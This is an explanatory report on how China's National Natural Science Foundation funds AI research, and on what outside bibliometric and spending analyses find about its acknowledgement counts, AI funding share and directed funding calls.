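# How the National Natural Science Foundation of China influences Chinese AI research, and what outside analyses have found

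## The NSFC and what a funding acknowledgement records

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the Chinese state's main competitive funder of basic research. It gives grants to scientists at universities and research institutes across the natural sciences, engineering and medicine. Most Chinese papers on artificial intelligence (AI) in the large bibliographic databases acknowledge its funding, and analysts outside China use those acknowledgements to study the state's part in AI research. Their value as evidence depends on how the NSFC gives out its money and how the acknowledgements are counted.

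The foundation dates from February 1986. Earlier that decade, 89 members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had written to the country's leaders to propose a national science fund that would draw on foreign experience, according to the NSFC's 2026 budget, *国家自然科学基金委员会2026年度部门预算* (2026). The Ministry of Science and Technology manages the foundation as a "public institution", according to *National Natural Science Foundation of China 2019 Annual Budget* (2020), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In China, a public institution is a state-led body whose staff are not civil servants.

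### Size

Li (2026) reports in *NSFC supports nearly 59,000 science projects with over $5 billion in funding* that the NSFC awarded 37.07 billion yuan ($5.38 billion) to about 58,800 projects in 2025. The NSFC's accounts for that year, *国家自然科学基金委员会2025年度部门决算* (2026), record 43.84 billion yuan in project spending from the fund, which is a different measure from awards. Over its first 40 years, the foundation supported about 880,000 projects with 460.8 billion yuan, according to CGTN's *China boosts 2026 science funding, focusing on basic research* (2026).

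The central government raised its allocation to the fund by 6.09 percent for 2026, to 41.86 billion yuan. The number of grants is growing faster. In August 2026 the NSFC announced more than 69,560 projects, about 31 percent more than a year earlier, according to Jin's *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects*. That percentage is consistent with a comparison to the main application round of 2025, in which the NSFC approved 53,159 projects (Hainan University, 2025). Compared with all of 2025, the rise is closer to 18 percent, though the NSFC may still add to the 2026 total.

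The NSFC is usually compared with the US National Science Foundation (the US NSF). The US NSF committed about $8.17 billion to grants, fellowships and other awards in fiscal 2025, according to an analysis by the journal *Science* that the news aggregator Briefly (2025) relayed. At market exchange rates, the NSFC's awards came to about two thirds of that amount. The comparison is rough because a yuan buys more research labour in China than its dollar equivalent does in the United States, and because the NSFC also funds medical research, which the US government funds mainly through the National Institutes of Health.

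### Who chooses the topic

Whether the NSFC steers research depends largely on who chooses a project's topic, which varies by grant line. The General Program is the largest line by funding. Under its management rules, *国家自然科学基金面上项目管理办法* (2026), researchers choose their own topics within the foundation's scope, usually for a four-year project. The NSFC sends each application to at least three referees drawn at random from a pool of experts in the field. A panel then votes by secret ballot, and a project needs the support of more than half the members present before the NSFC makes its decision.

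In 2025 the NSFC received 199,223 applications to the General Program and approved 23,034, or about 12 percent. These grants made up 30.69 percent of all award money and averaged about 494,000 yuan each, before overheads. The Young Scientists Fund (Category C), which also lets applicants choose their topic, made 24,051 awards, normally of 300,000 yuan each. Together, the two programs accounted for four fifths of the NSFC's projects in 2025 and half of its award money.

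Other programmes, such as the Major Research Plans, start from a list that the NSFC draws up. NYU Shanghai's summary for its faculty, *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026), covers 17 such plans. One plan, on new AI methods, offers about nine grants of 2 to 5 million yuan each, under headings such as "world models" (AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings behave) that are consistent with physical laws. The NSFC also runs joint funds with companies, which share the cost. A February 2026 call, NSFC's *2026年度国家自然科学基金企业创新发展联合基金项目指南（第二批）* (2026), lists research directions by company, beginning with the industrial production of certain plastics for China National Petroleum Corporation. The larger projects in that call average about 10 million yuan, some twenty times a General Program grant.

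Researchers in Shanghai won 5,484 NSFC projects worth 3.91 billion yuan in 2025, according to the municipal science and technology commission, STCSM. The Major Program, the Major Research Plans and the joint funds accounted for 204 of these projects, or less than 4 percent, but more than 13 percent of the money. The national split may differ because Shanghai has unusually strong universities. These figures also probably understate the share of directed research, because some other programs fund both directed and open research. For instance, NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Original Exploration Project* explains that the Original Exploration Project has one route with no restriction on direction and another in which the NSFC sets the questions.

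The NSFC has some influence even when applicants choose their own topics. The panels that vote on General Program projects must consider the balance between disciplines. The application rules in the NSFC's project guide for 2026, *2026年度国家自然科学基金项目指南（上册）*, also require every applicant to label the proposal either "free exploration", meaning work driven by curiosity with no present application in view, or "goal-oriented", meaning work that answers an economic, social or national need. In several funding lines, including the General Program, referees assess the two kinds separately, which gives the NSFC a way to favour one over the other. But applicants choose the label themselves, so a researcher who would have worked on image recognition anyway can present the project as an answer to a national need.

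### From a grant to a count

*Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data* (Paul-Hus, Desrochers and Costas, 2016) reproduces, as an example, the record of a single-author mathematics paper from 2015. The author thanks two referees and names four sources of support: NSFC grant 11201073, a Japanese postdoctoral fellowship, a foundation in Fujian Province, and a programme for nonlinear analysis.

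When the NSFC makes an award, it has a record of the amount, the funding line, the proposal and the people involved, but very little of this appears in the resulting papers. The General Program rules require researchers to acknowledge NSFC support when they publish a project's results, but a typical acknowledgement gives only the funder's name and a grant number. The mathematician's note has no amounts, and a reader cannot tell whether the NSFC grant paid for most of the work or for a conference trip. When a paper has several authors, the acknowledgement often omits which author held which grant.

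Authors then decide which papers carry the grant number, and they have reasons to include it on many. Changzhou University (2025) instructed its grant holders to list in their progress reports only publications that carry the grant's number. Universities also commonly tie promotion to winning NSFC grants, a practice that an evaluation in the NSFC accounts criticizes. General Program projects that closed in 2025 averaged 11.82 reported papers each in Science Citation Index journals. At the current average grant size, that would be about 42,000 yuan ($6,000) per paper, and some of those papers will also credit other grants.

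Next, a database has to record the statement. Web of Science, a large commercial index of journals, began collecting funding acknowledgements in August 2008. It stores their full text and extracts funders' names and grant numbers into separate fields. Paul-Hus and colleagues checked its coverage across more than 11 million publications from 2009 to 2015 and found large gaps. Web of Science processed only acknowledgements in English, whatever the language of the paper. Its main science index included them only for research articles and reviews, and it did not collect them for the humanities. A blank field can thus mean that the authors had no grant, that they did not mention it, or that the database did not collect the acknowledgement. The analysis covered journal indexes, whereas much AI research appears in conference proceedings, so its figures are weak evidence about coverage there.

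Extracting funding data from acknowledgements also introduces errors. Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016), in *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, read the acknowledgements of 7,510 British cancer papers from 2011 by hand and compared them with the database entries. Web of Science had picked up about 93 percent of the papers that named a funder, and it rarely reported funding where there was none, but its list of funders was wrong in about 32 percent of cases. The data are therefore good for identifying whether a paper was funded, but much less reliable for identifying whether a particular body funded it. The test covered British cancer research, and the error rate for a funder as large and familiar as the NSFC could be lower.

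An analyst must still standardize the funders' names. Authors write NSFC, NNSFC or NNSF, spell the name out in several ways, and sometimes get it wrong. An analyst who merges too few variants will miss NSFC-funded papers, while merging too many will bring in papers funded by other bodies. In the mathematician's record, the provincial body appears as the "National Science Foundation of Fujian Province". Anyone who searched for "National Science Foundation" and assumed every match was the US NSF would misattribute that support.

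The usual counting method gives every funder on a paper full credit, so the mathematics paper would count once for each of its four sources, and the shares of all funders can add up to well over 100 percent. Comparing countries is also difficult because their papers name funders at different rates. Grassano and colleagues cite a study of papers from 2009 in which 70.3 percent of Chinese papers named a funder, against 44.1 percent of American ones. The gap may come partly from how many researchers hold grants and partly from how often they mention them, and a high NSFC share among Chinese papers reflects both.

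### Improper acknowledgements

Some authors credit grants that had nothing to do with the paper. Zhang (2026), in *Misconduct in Funding Acknowledgments in Research Papers and Countermeasures*, examined the misconduct notices that the NSFC published on its website from 2021 to 2025, which covered 132 cases and 314 papers. Of these papers, 282 (89.8 percent) named at least one funder, 106 named more than two, and six named seven.

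Zhang then classified the 201 funding sources that the papers cited. The most common fault was using a grant without permission, which Zhang found in 53 sources. Another 18 were projects that had already expired, four had no connection with the paper, two had recording errors, and one did not exist. That makes 78 faulty sources, or 39 percent, if no source falls into two categories. Because Zhang counted sources, this is not the share of papers with a fault. A fictitious grant adds NSFC support that never existed to the statistics, while an expired one may well have paid for the early stages of the work.

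Zhang mainly blames evaluation systems that reward funded papers. Zhang also says that host institutions and journals fail to check funding claims, and that funders give them no convenient tool for doing so. If this is right, no one reliably catches false acknowledgements before they enter the database.

The 39 percent figure cannot serve as an estimate for Chinese papers in general, because every paper in the sample came from a case in which the NSFC had already found misconduct. People who fake data or buy manuscripts are probably more willing than others to misuse a grant number. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because people have little reason to complain about a misused grant number in an otherwise sound paper, so few such papers appear in the notices. To estimate the true rate, someone would have to check a random sample of papers that credit the NSFC against the files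 of the grants they name.

### Credit, cause and choice of topic

Three claims are easy to confuse when a paper thanks the NSFC. The weakest is that the paper credits the NSFC. A database count can establish this, subject to errors in extraction and name-matching.

To say that the NSFC made the paper possible is a much stronger claim, since it means that the work would not have happened, or not in the same form, without the grant. Readers cannot tell from the acknowledgement whether that is true. The authors may have had three other grants, and their university may have paid their salaries. Lack of money is also not always what holds a project back. General Program projects that closed in 2025 had spent on average only 76.46 percent of their budgets, according to the NSFC. The grant may matter far more to an early-career scientist. In the NSFC's survey, 89.3 percent of Category C grant holders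 said it was the first national project they had led. A proper test would compare researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one.

The claim that the NSFC determined a paper's topic needs different evidence again, because a grant can be indispensable to a project whose subject the researcher chose freely. The General Program exists to support such projects. The grant number is more useful here than the funder's name because it identifies the specific project. The NSFC must publish the application abstracts and final reports of completed General Program projects, so an analyst can compare what a researcher proposed with what the paper contains. For a grant from a Major Research Plan or a joint fund, the analyst can also compare the paper with the topics listed in the call. A match would not show that the call changed anyone's plans, since some applicants will have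 worked on the subject for years and applied because the call suited them. Only their earlier publications can show whether they changed direction.

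## How often AI papers credit the NSFC, and on which topics

The most complete count of AI papers that credit the NSFC dates from 2021 and covers papers up to October 2020. It found that about 70 percent of AI papers with Chinese authors named the foundation. A second 2021 study, limited to journal articles, suggests a broadly similar level. Both studies are now old for such a fast-moving field, and the newer studies of AI funding measure other things.

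### Journal articles to May 2020

Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021), in *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, built a list of AI search terms and ran it on Web of Science. They started with ten core terms, such as "machine learning" and "expert system", and tested 204 more. They added a new term if the core terms already captured at least 70 percent of the articles it found, and dropped it if they captured less than 30 percent. For terms in between, they read 25 abstracts that the core terms had missed and kept the term if more than half were about AI. They also included every article in Web of Science's own AI category. This gave them 464,373 journal articles from 1991 to May 2020.

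Other definitions of AI give very different totals. For the years from 2010, this search returned 337,174 articles. The phrase "artificial intelligence" alone returned 13,310, and a list from the World Intellectual Property Organization returned 532,314, many of them health studies that use ordinary statistics. Any count of NSFC-credited AI papers therefore depends on how the analyst defines AI, but comparisons between funders within one search are more reliable.

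Chinese authors were the most likely to name a funder. From 2009 on, 88.6 percent of AI articles with Chinese authors did, compared with 72.5 percent for the United States, 69.8 percent for Britain and 30.6 percent for India. Between 2015 and May 2020, more than 56,000 articles credited the NSFC, more than the next 14 funders combined.

That was a rise of 242 percent on 2009–2014. Over the same periods, articles crediting the US NSF rose by 62 percent and those crediting the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) by 72 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from the growth of Chinese research as a whole. China overtook the United States in AI articles in 2011, when the American share was about a fifth of the world total, and by 2020 China's share was just under 45 percent. The world total roughly doubled between the first and second halves of the 2010s. The number of articles crediting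 the NSFC would therefore have risen steeply even if it had funded the same fraction of Chinese AI papers throughout.

Liu and colleagues do not report what share of Chinese articles credited the NSFC, but their figures allow a rough estimate. A 242 percent rise to 56,000 implies about 16,000 articles crediting the NSFC in the earlier period, or 72,000 in all. They counted about 118,000 articles with Chinese authors since 1991, so at least 61 percent of these credited the NSFC, if nearly all articles that did so have a Chinese author. The share for recent years must be higher, because the 118,000 include articles from before Web of Science collected funding data.

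Articles from 2016 and 2017 that credited the NSFC had been cited 16.7 times on average by May 2020, nearly as often as those crediting the US NSF (18.0) but much less often than those crediting the NIH (27.4). They were cited more often than articles crediting the European Union or the main funders in Canada, Japan and South Korea. These averages are not adjusted for differences between fields, which matter most for the NIH because it funds medicine, or for researchers' tendency to cite others from their own country.

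The study's largest gap is that it excludes conference papers, so its counts provide little information about the NSFC's role in AI research published at conferences.

### The count behind the 70 percent

Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), mostly from CSET, used a much broader set of papers in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*. They merged Web of Science with two other international databases, Dimensions and Microsoft Academic Graph, and with the Chinese National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large Chinese-language collection. They treated two records as the same paper if at least three of six details matched, such as title, year and authors' surnames, and then compared titles and abstracts to find the remaining duplicates. This reduced 382.8 million records to 237.6 million.

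They then sorted 104.9 million papers into 126,915 research clusters, which are groups of papers that cite one another and serve as proxies for research topics. They identified AI papers using a language model trained on abstracts that authors had filed under AI categories on a preprint server, and used a keyword search for papers in Chinese. They counted a cluster as AI if more than half its papers were identified as AI. The resulting 600 sizeable clusters contained 1,032,850 papers. This total therefore includes some papers that are not about AI and leaves out AI papers in other clusters, such as an image-recognition paper that mostly cites radiology papers.

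In these 600 clusters, 355,068 papers had an author in China and 256,526 credited the NSFC, a ratio of 72 percent. The published share is slightly lower, at 69 percent in the text and 70.2 percent in a table, with no explanation of the difference. The 72 percent figure assumes that every paper crediting the NSFC has an author in China. The databases record no country for 40.6 million of the 104.9 million clustered papers, so some papers probably count toward the NSFC's total but not China's.

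Missing funding data have the opposite effect. Of the clustered papers in all fields, 86.9 million name no funder, and Rahkovsky and colleagues warn that this makes direct comparisons between funders impossible. To exclude similarly named bodies, the team's text search also accepted "National Science Foundation" only with "US" or "U.S." attached, which American authors often leave out. The figure of 12 percent of American AI papers for the US NSF is therefore probably too low, although institutional identifiers in two of the databases will have recovered some of the missed papers.

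To get around the missing data, the team calculated the percentage of papers in each of the 600 AI clusters that credited each funder, whatever the authors' country, and then took each funder's median. The NSFC's median share was 19.3 percent. The US NSF had the second highest of the six funders in the study, at 1.7 percent. The NSFC was credited on roughly a fifth or more of the world's papers in half of the clusters, so its lead does not come from just a few very large topics.

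In these clusters, the NSFC received 75 percent of the 340,238 credits to the six funders that Rahkovsky and colleagues chose, according to their table. They describe this as 75 percent of all the funded papers, but the NSFC's share of all funded AI papers must be well below that, because across all fields, more than half of the papers that name a funder name one outside the six.

### Why the share can be so high

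Most papers can credit a funder that rejects most applications, because a paper needs only one author with a grant. If every paper had four authors, and each independently had a 27 percent chance of bringing an NSFC grant, about 72 percent of papers would credit the NSFC. This is only an illustration, since real co-authors often share a laboratory and its grants, but it shows how 70 percent of papers can credit the NSFC when most researchers have no grant of their own.

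In 2017, about 63 percent of Chinese papers across all fields had five or more authors, compared with 45 percent in the rest of the world, according to Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020) in *The dominance of big teams in China's scientific output*. They also found that 17.5 percent of NSFC-credited papers named the Ministry of Science and Technology, which ran larger, more directed programmes. Of the papers the ministry supported, 73.3 percent also credited the NSFC. A newer study of team size, *Not Just Large* (2026), puts the ministry's share of NSFC-credited papers at 24.33 percent. Neither estimate of the ministry's share is specific to AI. When a paper credits both funders, any influence on its topic could have come from the ministry rather than the NSFC.

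### Fast-growing topics

If the NSFC were steering researchers towards promising subjects, papers crediting it might be concentrated in topics that were about to grow. Rahkovsky and colleagues tried to predict such topics. They defined "extreme growth" as a rise of at least 8 percent a year in a cluster's share of world research output from May 2020 to May 2023. Their formula gave most weight to how young a cluster's papers were, then to how recently the cluster had peaked, and less to its papers in leading journals and conferences and the age of its citations. It predicted extreme growth for 161 of the 600 AI clusters.

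The forecasts were weak. The team tested the method on three earlier periods and scored it by dividing the number of correct predictions by the sum of correct predictions, false alarms and misses. A perfect forecast scores 1. For AI clusters the average was 0.19, and individual tests ranged from 0.08 to 0.43. If the method flagged as many clusters as actually grew fast, a score of 0.19 means that about a third of the flagged clusters did so. The formula flagged 27 percent of AI clusters. If a similar share grew fast, random picks would score about 0.15, so the method was not much better than guessing.

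With that caution, the table compares the six funders using two percentages. The first is the percentage of a funder's papers that are in flagged clusters. The second is the percentage of clusters that were flagged, counting only the half in which the funder's share was above its own median.

| Funder | Papers in AI clusters | Papers in flagged clusters | Flagged share of its clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
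| NSFC | 256,526 | 39.9% | 30.7% |
| US NSF | 22,984 | 40.6% | 35.0% |
| NIH | 18,821 | 43.7% | 30.0% |
| European Commission | 18,731 | 25.1% | 21.9% |
| Japan Society for the Promotion of Science | 16,139 | 30.7% | 26.7% |
| European Research Council | 7,037 | 42.6% | 36.2% |

Rahkovsky and colleagues conclude from the cluster count that the US NSF focuses more on fast-growing topics. The gap between 30.7 and 35 percent is about 13 clusters out of 300, which is a small difference to base a conclusion on when the forecast is so uncertain. The two funders' shares are almost equal when papers are counted instead of clusters.

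Among Chinese papers, about 80 percent of those in flagged clusters credit the NSFC, against 68 percent of those in other AI clusters. (This again assumes that all NSFC-credited papers have Chinese authors.) The foundation may have favoured newer subjects, or the researchers who win its grants may move into new subjects early. The difference could also come from timing rather than choice of topic, because the formula favours clusters with many recent papers, which were published when the NSFC was funding more research and databases were recording funders more fully.

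### Computer vision, language and fairness

Computer vision, the analysis of images and video, is the NSFC's clearest strength. Rahkovsky and colleagues list the top five flagged clusters in each of four areas. The NSFC exceeded its median share in four of the five vision clusters, and in object detection it was the only one of the six funders to exceed its own median. It also exceeded its median in three of the robotics clusters, but in only one each for language processing and general machine learning.

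These results mostly reflect which topics Chinese researchers work on. They wrote 58 percent of the papers on object detection, so a funder that backed Chinese scientists without regard to topic would also have a high share there. Clusters where the NSFC's share and the Chinese share diverge are more informative. Chinese authors wrote 35 percent of the papers on neural conversation models, a forerunner of today's chatbots, yet the NSFC's share was below its median of 19.3 percent, so at most about 55 percent of those Chinese papers can have credited it. In soft robotics and autonomous driving, Chinese authors wrote only 24 percent of the papers, but the NSFC's share still exceeded its median, so at least 80 percent of the Chinese papers must have credited it.

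Those gaps are too large to be rounding errors, but steering is only one possible cause. Company laboratories, which have less need of state grants, may have written more of the conversation papers. Language researchers also favour conferences, and funding records for conference papers may be poorer.

In the cluster of papers on bias and fairness in AI, the NSFC was the only one of the six funders to fall below its own median, a result that Rahkovsky and colleagues single out. This is the finding easiest to overread, because Chinese authors wrote only 1 percent of the papers. Even if the NSFC had funded all of those, its share would have been around 1 percent, far below its median of 19.3 percent. The result shows that few researchers in China were publishing on fairness, but not whether this was due to the funder's choices or the authors'. Telling these apart would require data on how many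 fairness proposals the NSFC received and how many it rejected.

Fairness is not a special case in the study's own table, either. The NSFC was also the only funder below its median in interpretable machine learning, which aims to make models' decisions understandable, and in imitation learning, in which robots learn from demonstrations. Chinese authors wrote 9 percent of the papers in each, so the NSFC could not have reached its median there. The low Chinese presence in fairness research is still striking, given that Chinese authors wrote 37 percent of the papers in the flagged clusters overall. (The text of the study says 48.6 percent, which does not match its table.)

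### Studies since 2021

None of the more recent studies recalculates the China-wide share, so the figure of about 70 percent has not been updated for the years since large language models came to dominate much of the field. These studies cover parts of AI research and usually group funders into broad types.

Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, come closest to measuring how often AI papers credit the NSFC. They examined 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other researchers use or adapt. In 2023–2025, about 64 percent of the papers written entirely in China credited public funding, the highest share of any group of countries, and only 0.6 percent relied on private funding alone. The public category includes the NSFC along with other agencies, universities and public computing centres, so by this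 measure at most about 64 percent of these papers credited the NSFC.

That does not necessarily mean the NSFC has lost ground since 2020. In the whole collection, 44 percent of papers had no funding section or acknowledgement, and 47 percent of the computer science papers had no data on the authors' country. Trišović and Sivaloganathan's sample also includes papers from other sciences that mention a model in passing.

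Trišović and Sivaloganathan also found that, across all countries, papers with only public funding were 5 percentage points more likely than papers with no identified funder to use models that anyone can download. Chinese papers fit this pattern. Of those that used or extended a model, only 3 percent depended on one available solely through a company's online interface. They present the link as an association, not an effect of funding. Researchers who prefer open models may be more likely to hold public grants.

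Two other studies focus on conference papers, the main gap in the 2021 journal count. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, collected foundation-model papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Among the papers with information on the type of funder, 848, or about 85 percent, credited government funding. They used a language model to extract the details and asked it for each funder's country and type but not its name, so the results do not separate the NSFC from other Chinese government funders.

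Hao and colleagues could identify the type of funder for only 998 of the 6,517 papers they collected, or 15.3 percent, which looks too low. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used the commercial database Scopus and found a funder for 61 percent of 49,811 papers from ten top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded 51 percent of the papers, and large technology companies funded 10 percent. The two studies cover different years and papers, but Hao and colleagues' use of a language model to extract the information probably explains part of the gap. When they checked the model on hardware details, it found the number of processors in 116 papers, while human readers found it in 172.

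Gnewuch and Ruas name the most frequent funders in the wider network of papers that cite, or are cited by, the conference papers they studied. The top three are all European, led by the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme with 3 percent of mentions. The NSFC's absence from the top three is hard to reconcile with the earlier counts. A likely reason is that its mentions were split among its many spellings, since the team describes merging variant names only for companies.

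The Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project, publishes a searchable map of research clusters. In its *Federal funding underpins American research across 'hot' AI + bio research clusters*, Batalis looked at 15 fast-growing clusters in AI and biology, on subjects such as drug design and crop disease. The United States and China published similar numbers of papers in these clusters. The papers credited the NSFC more often than any other funder in the world, and three other Chinese agencies were in the top ten.

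Only about a third of the papers (9,109) had funding data. The ranking also lists at least one of the NIH's 27 institutes separately from the NIH itself, so NIH funding may be spread over several entries while the NSFC's is in one. Combining the NIH entries could shrink or eliminate the NSFC's lead.

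## What grant records and funding calls show about steering

Most Chinese AI papers credit the NSFC, yet AI received only about 1 to 3 percent of the foundation's grant money in 2018. Grant records explain much of this contrast. The NSFC's calls for proposals are better evidence than grant records of what it wants researchers to study, but they account for a small part of its spending.

### AI's share of the money

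Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a report for CSET, estimated AI's share of NSFC grant funding in two ways. They first searched the titles and abstracts of grants that began in 2018, worth $3.8 billion, for terms such as "deep learning", "computer vision" and "random forest" (a common statistical method). They found 1,268 grants worth $118 million, or 3.1 percent of the total. They also used the NSFC's own breakdown of General Program funding, which classified 1.2 percent as AI, or 3.2 percent with automation included. They suspected that the keyword estimate was too high because several of the largest matching grants had little to do with AI, though the search would also have missed AI projects that used other terms.

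Acharya and Arnold used these percentages to help estimate the Chinese state's total spending on AI research. The finance ministry reported 64.9 billion yuan of public spending on basic research in 2018, of which NSFC grants made up less than half. They assumed that AI's share of the rest was the same, which gave 650 million to 2 billion yuan ($90 million to $290 million) for basic AI research. They used a different set of programmes to estimate spending on applied AI research and development at 11 to 37 billion yuan. They warned that the component figures "should not be cited on their own", because the assumptions behind each are good enough only for an order of magnitude. Even so, basic research is only about 5 percent of civilian AI spending in both their low and high estimates. Most of the money the state could have used to steer AI research in 2018 was therefore probably outside the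 NSFC.

Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, found a much lower figure of $32 million, or 1.0 percent of the $3.25 billion in NSFC spending they examined. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, and wanted a Chinese figure to compare with the American one. They therefore used the US government's definition, which counts a project as AI only if it does not belong mainly in another category, such as robotics or cybersecurity. They counted five of the seven branches in the NSFC's AI section, including machine learning and language processing, and left out "intelligent systems and applications" and AI inspired by neuroscience.

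That exclusion explains most of the gap between their figure and CSET's 1.2 percent. The NSFC reported 139 million yuan in General Program funding for the whole AI section, of which the five branches received 102 million. The gap with CSET's estimate is wider because its keyword search also finds grants outside the AI section, such as a medical project that uses machine learning. The American definition is just as strict when applied to US spending. The 2020 US budget estimate listed $654.4 million as AI and another $319.1 million of AI work under other headings.

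Colvin and colleagues looked at four Chinese funding channels and judged only the NSFC's figures credibly comparable with US spending. The NSFC publishes the amount and subject code of each award, and its money comes almost entirely from the central government and pays for research. They could not separate central from local money in the National Key R&D Programs, which the science ministry runs to meet practical goals. The state's AI "megaproject" published a total budget but not the size of each award, and government guidance funds buy shares in companies. They still advised against comparing the NSFC directly with the US NSF, whose grants can cover up to two months of a lead researcher's salary, while NSFC grants cannot pay lead researchers at all.

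In their breakdown by programme, about two thirds of the AI money went through open-topic grants (the General Program and the youth grants), and about 14 percent through directed ones (Major Projects, Major Research Plans and joint funds). The same method could understate directed funding today, because the NSFC now runs a Major Research Plan on AI through its interdisciplinary department.

In a 2025 paper led by a member of the NSFC's information sciences department, NSFC staff and university colleagues report that applications for AI grants in 2024 were 2.06 times their 2018 level, while grants were 1.46 times and grant money 1.55 times. An applicant's chance of success therefore fell by nearly 30 percent. The NSFC's total funding grew by only about a fifth between 2018 and 2025, so AI's share has probably risen, though not beyond a few percent. Researchers seem to have moved into AI faster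 than the NSFC moved its money, so it looks more as if the NSFC followed researchers than steered them. But some of them may have applied because they expected the NSFC to favour AI.

### Small sums, many credits

The 3 percent and the 70 percent are shares of different things. AI is a small part of Chinese science, so a foundation that funds every field can spend 3 percent of its money on AI and still reach most AI researchers. It is less clear whether there are enough AI grants to account for all the papers. *Artificial Intelligence-Related Research Funding by the U.S. National Science Foundation* (Habibollahi Najaf Abadi, He and Pecht, 2020) reports 595 new grants, worth $59.1 million, in the NSFC's AI section in 2019. That year, more than 18,000 AI papers in Web of Science credited the NSFC, or about 30 for every new grant.

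Small grants explain part of this. The average grant in CSET's keyword sample was about $93,000, while the US NSF's AI-related awards from 2010 to 2019 averaged about $418,000. The same sum therefore pays for more than four times as many grants in China, which gives authors more grant numbers to cite.

Each grant also produces several papers. General Program projects that closed in 2025 reported nearly 12 papers each. At that rate, 595 new grants a year would lead to about 7,000 papers annually, well short of 18,000. Even that estimate is high, because the AI section averaged only 377 new grants a year over the decade.

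Papers that cite several grants increase the shortfall. If every paper named two grants from the AI section, those 7,000 credits would cover only 3,500 papers.

Most of the remaining papers must therefore come from grants that the NSFC classes as something else. CSET's keyword search covered all fields and found 1,268 grants that began in 2018. If that many grants began every year and each led to 12 papers, they would produce about 15,000 papers a year, or fewer if some papers cite several grants. Other papers probably come from grants whose abstracts never mention AI. A hydrologist who won a grant in 2016 to model floods might have been using neural networks by 2019, and a keyword search of papers would count the resulting work as AI. AI funding is similarly spread across fields at the US NSF, where the computing directorate made less than half of the AI-related awards by value.

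This explanation weakens the case that the NSFC steers researchers into AI. Its name could appear on many AI papers because researchers in many fields took up AI methods under grants they already had. But the calculation relies on averages from different years and fields. A direct check would be to look up the subject code of each NSFC grant cited in a random sample of AI papers.

### What the calls ask for

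The NSFC's intentions are clearest in its Major Research Plan on "explainable and generalizable" AI, meaning methods whose decisions people can understand and that work beyond their training data. The NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), which CSET translated, says the plan's aim is to support China's "dominant" position in international scientific competition.

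The guide specifies the work more closely for larger grants. About 15 grants of 400,000 yuan were for broad questions, such as how large models reason step by step. Six of about 3 million yuan covered narrower topics, including automated theorem proving, simulated cells and the diagnosis of rare diseases. The three largest, of 8 to 12 million yuan, had detailed specifications. One team was to design a language model that stores its memory separately from its reasoning, and test the design by training a model with at least 7 billion parameters from scratch. Another was to build an operating system that evolves together with the AI model and the physical environment, and performs at least 50 percent better than when the three evolve separately.

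In its introduction to the translation, CSET emphasizes the range of approaches, from large generative models to AI modelled on the brain, and the subsidies for using AI in physics, health and materials science. On that reading, the NSFC is funding several routes to advanced AI instead of choosing one.

The aims in the NSFC's 2026 guide are worded almost identically to those in the 2025 guide, but the grants are different. The NSFC has dropped the small exploratory awards, according to NYU Shanghai's summary, and seven of the 11 topics apply AI to science, medicine or engineering. These include the design of stellarators (a type of fusion reactor), quantum physics and aerospace engines. The table compares the 2025 and 2026 rounds with the 2022 round, described in NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*. Each total is the planned number of grants multiplied by their planned size.

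| Round | Planned grants | Size of each (yuan) | Approximate total (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26–33 | 800,000 or 3 million | 34–44 million |
| 2025 | 24 | 400,000 to 12 million | 48–60 million |
| 2026 | 9 | 2–5 million | 22–30 million |

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, analysed an NSFC call in a comment that MERICS's *Industrial policy and technology* page dates to 4 March 2026. This was probably the call for the 2026 round, since the call Arcesati describes and the 2026 round both include fusion and biological engineering. University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) summarises Arcesati's view that the individual grants are modest but belong to a systematic effort to build AI into the sciences. The summary refers to "funded projects", but applications for the 2026 round stayed open until 16 March,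 so Arcesati can only have analysed plans. NSFC's interest in science predates this call, as medicine, biology and physics were already prominent in its *Notice on the Release of the "Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects"* (2023).

The 2025 round was worth about 0.15 percent of the total that Li reports for NSFC awards that year. It was much larger relative to funding for core AI research: at about $7 million to $8 million, it equalled 11 to 14 percent of everything the AI section awarded in 2019. A call of that size could matter a good deal to specialists in machine learning theory but have almost no effect on the thousands of researchers who use AI in other fields.

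The NSFC has issued other AI calls. Luong's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024), given to a body that advises Congress, cites a December 2023 plan for six projects on generative AI, meant to "enhance [China's] international competitiveness". On 30 September 2026, the NSFC released eight more application guides, according to 科学网's *自然科学基金委发布8个项目申请指南* (2026), including one for a joint AI fund with Shenzhen and one for young researchers who combine AI with energy science.

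Most of the NSFC's recent growth has been in grants that let researchers choose their own topics. In its main 2026 round, the NSFC made 12,046 more Category C youth awards and 3,400 more General Program awards than a year earlier, which together account for more than nine tenths of the increase in projects.

### Companies

Neither Luong nor the two spending studies measured how far China's leading AI companies depend on NSFC grants. Direct dependence is probably slight, because most NSFC money goes to universities and state research institutes. Luong's list of the ways the state supports AI companies includes subsidies, guidance funds, state shareholdings and government contracts, but not the NSFC. Companies such as Huawei and iFlytek host State Key Laboratories, which do research the government considers strategic, but the funding Luong cites for these laboratories came from two ministries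 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

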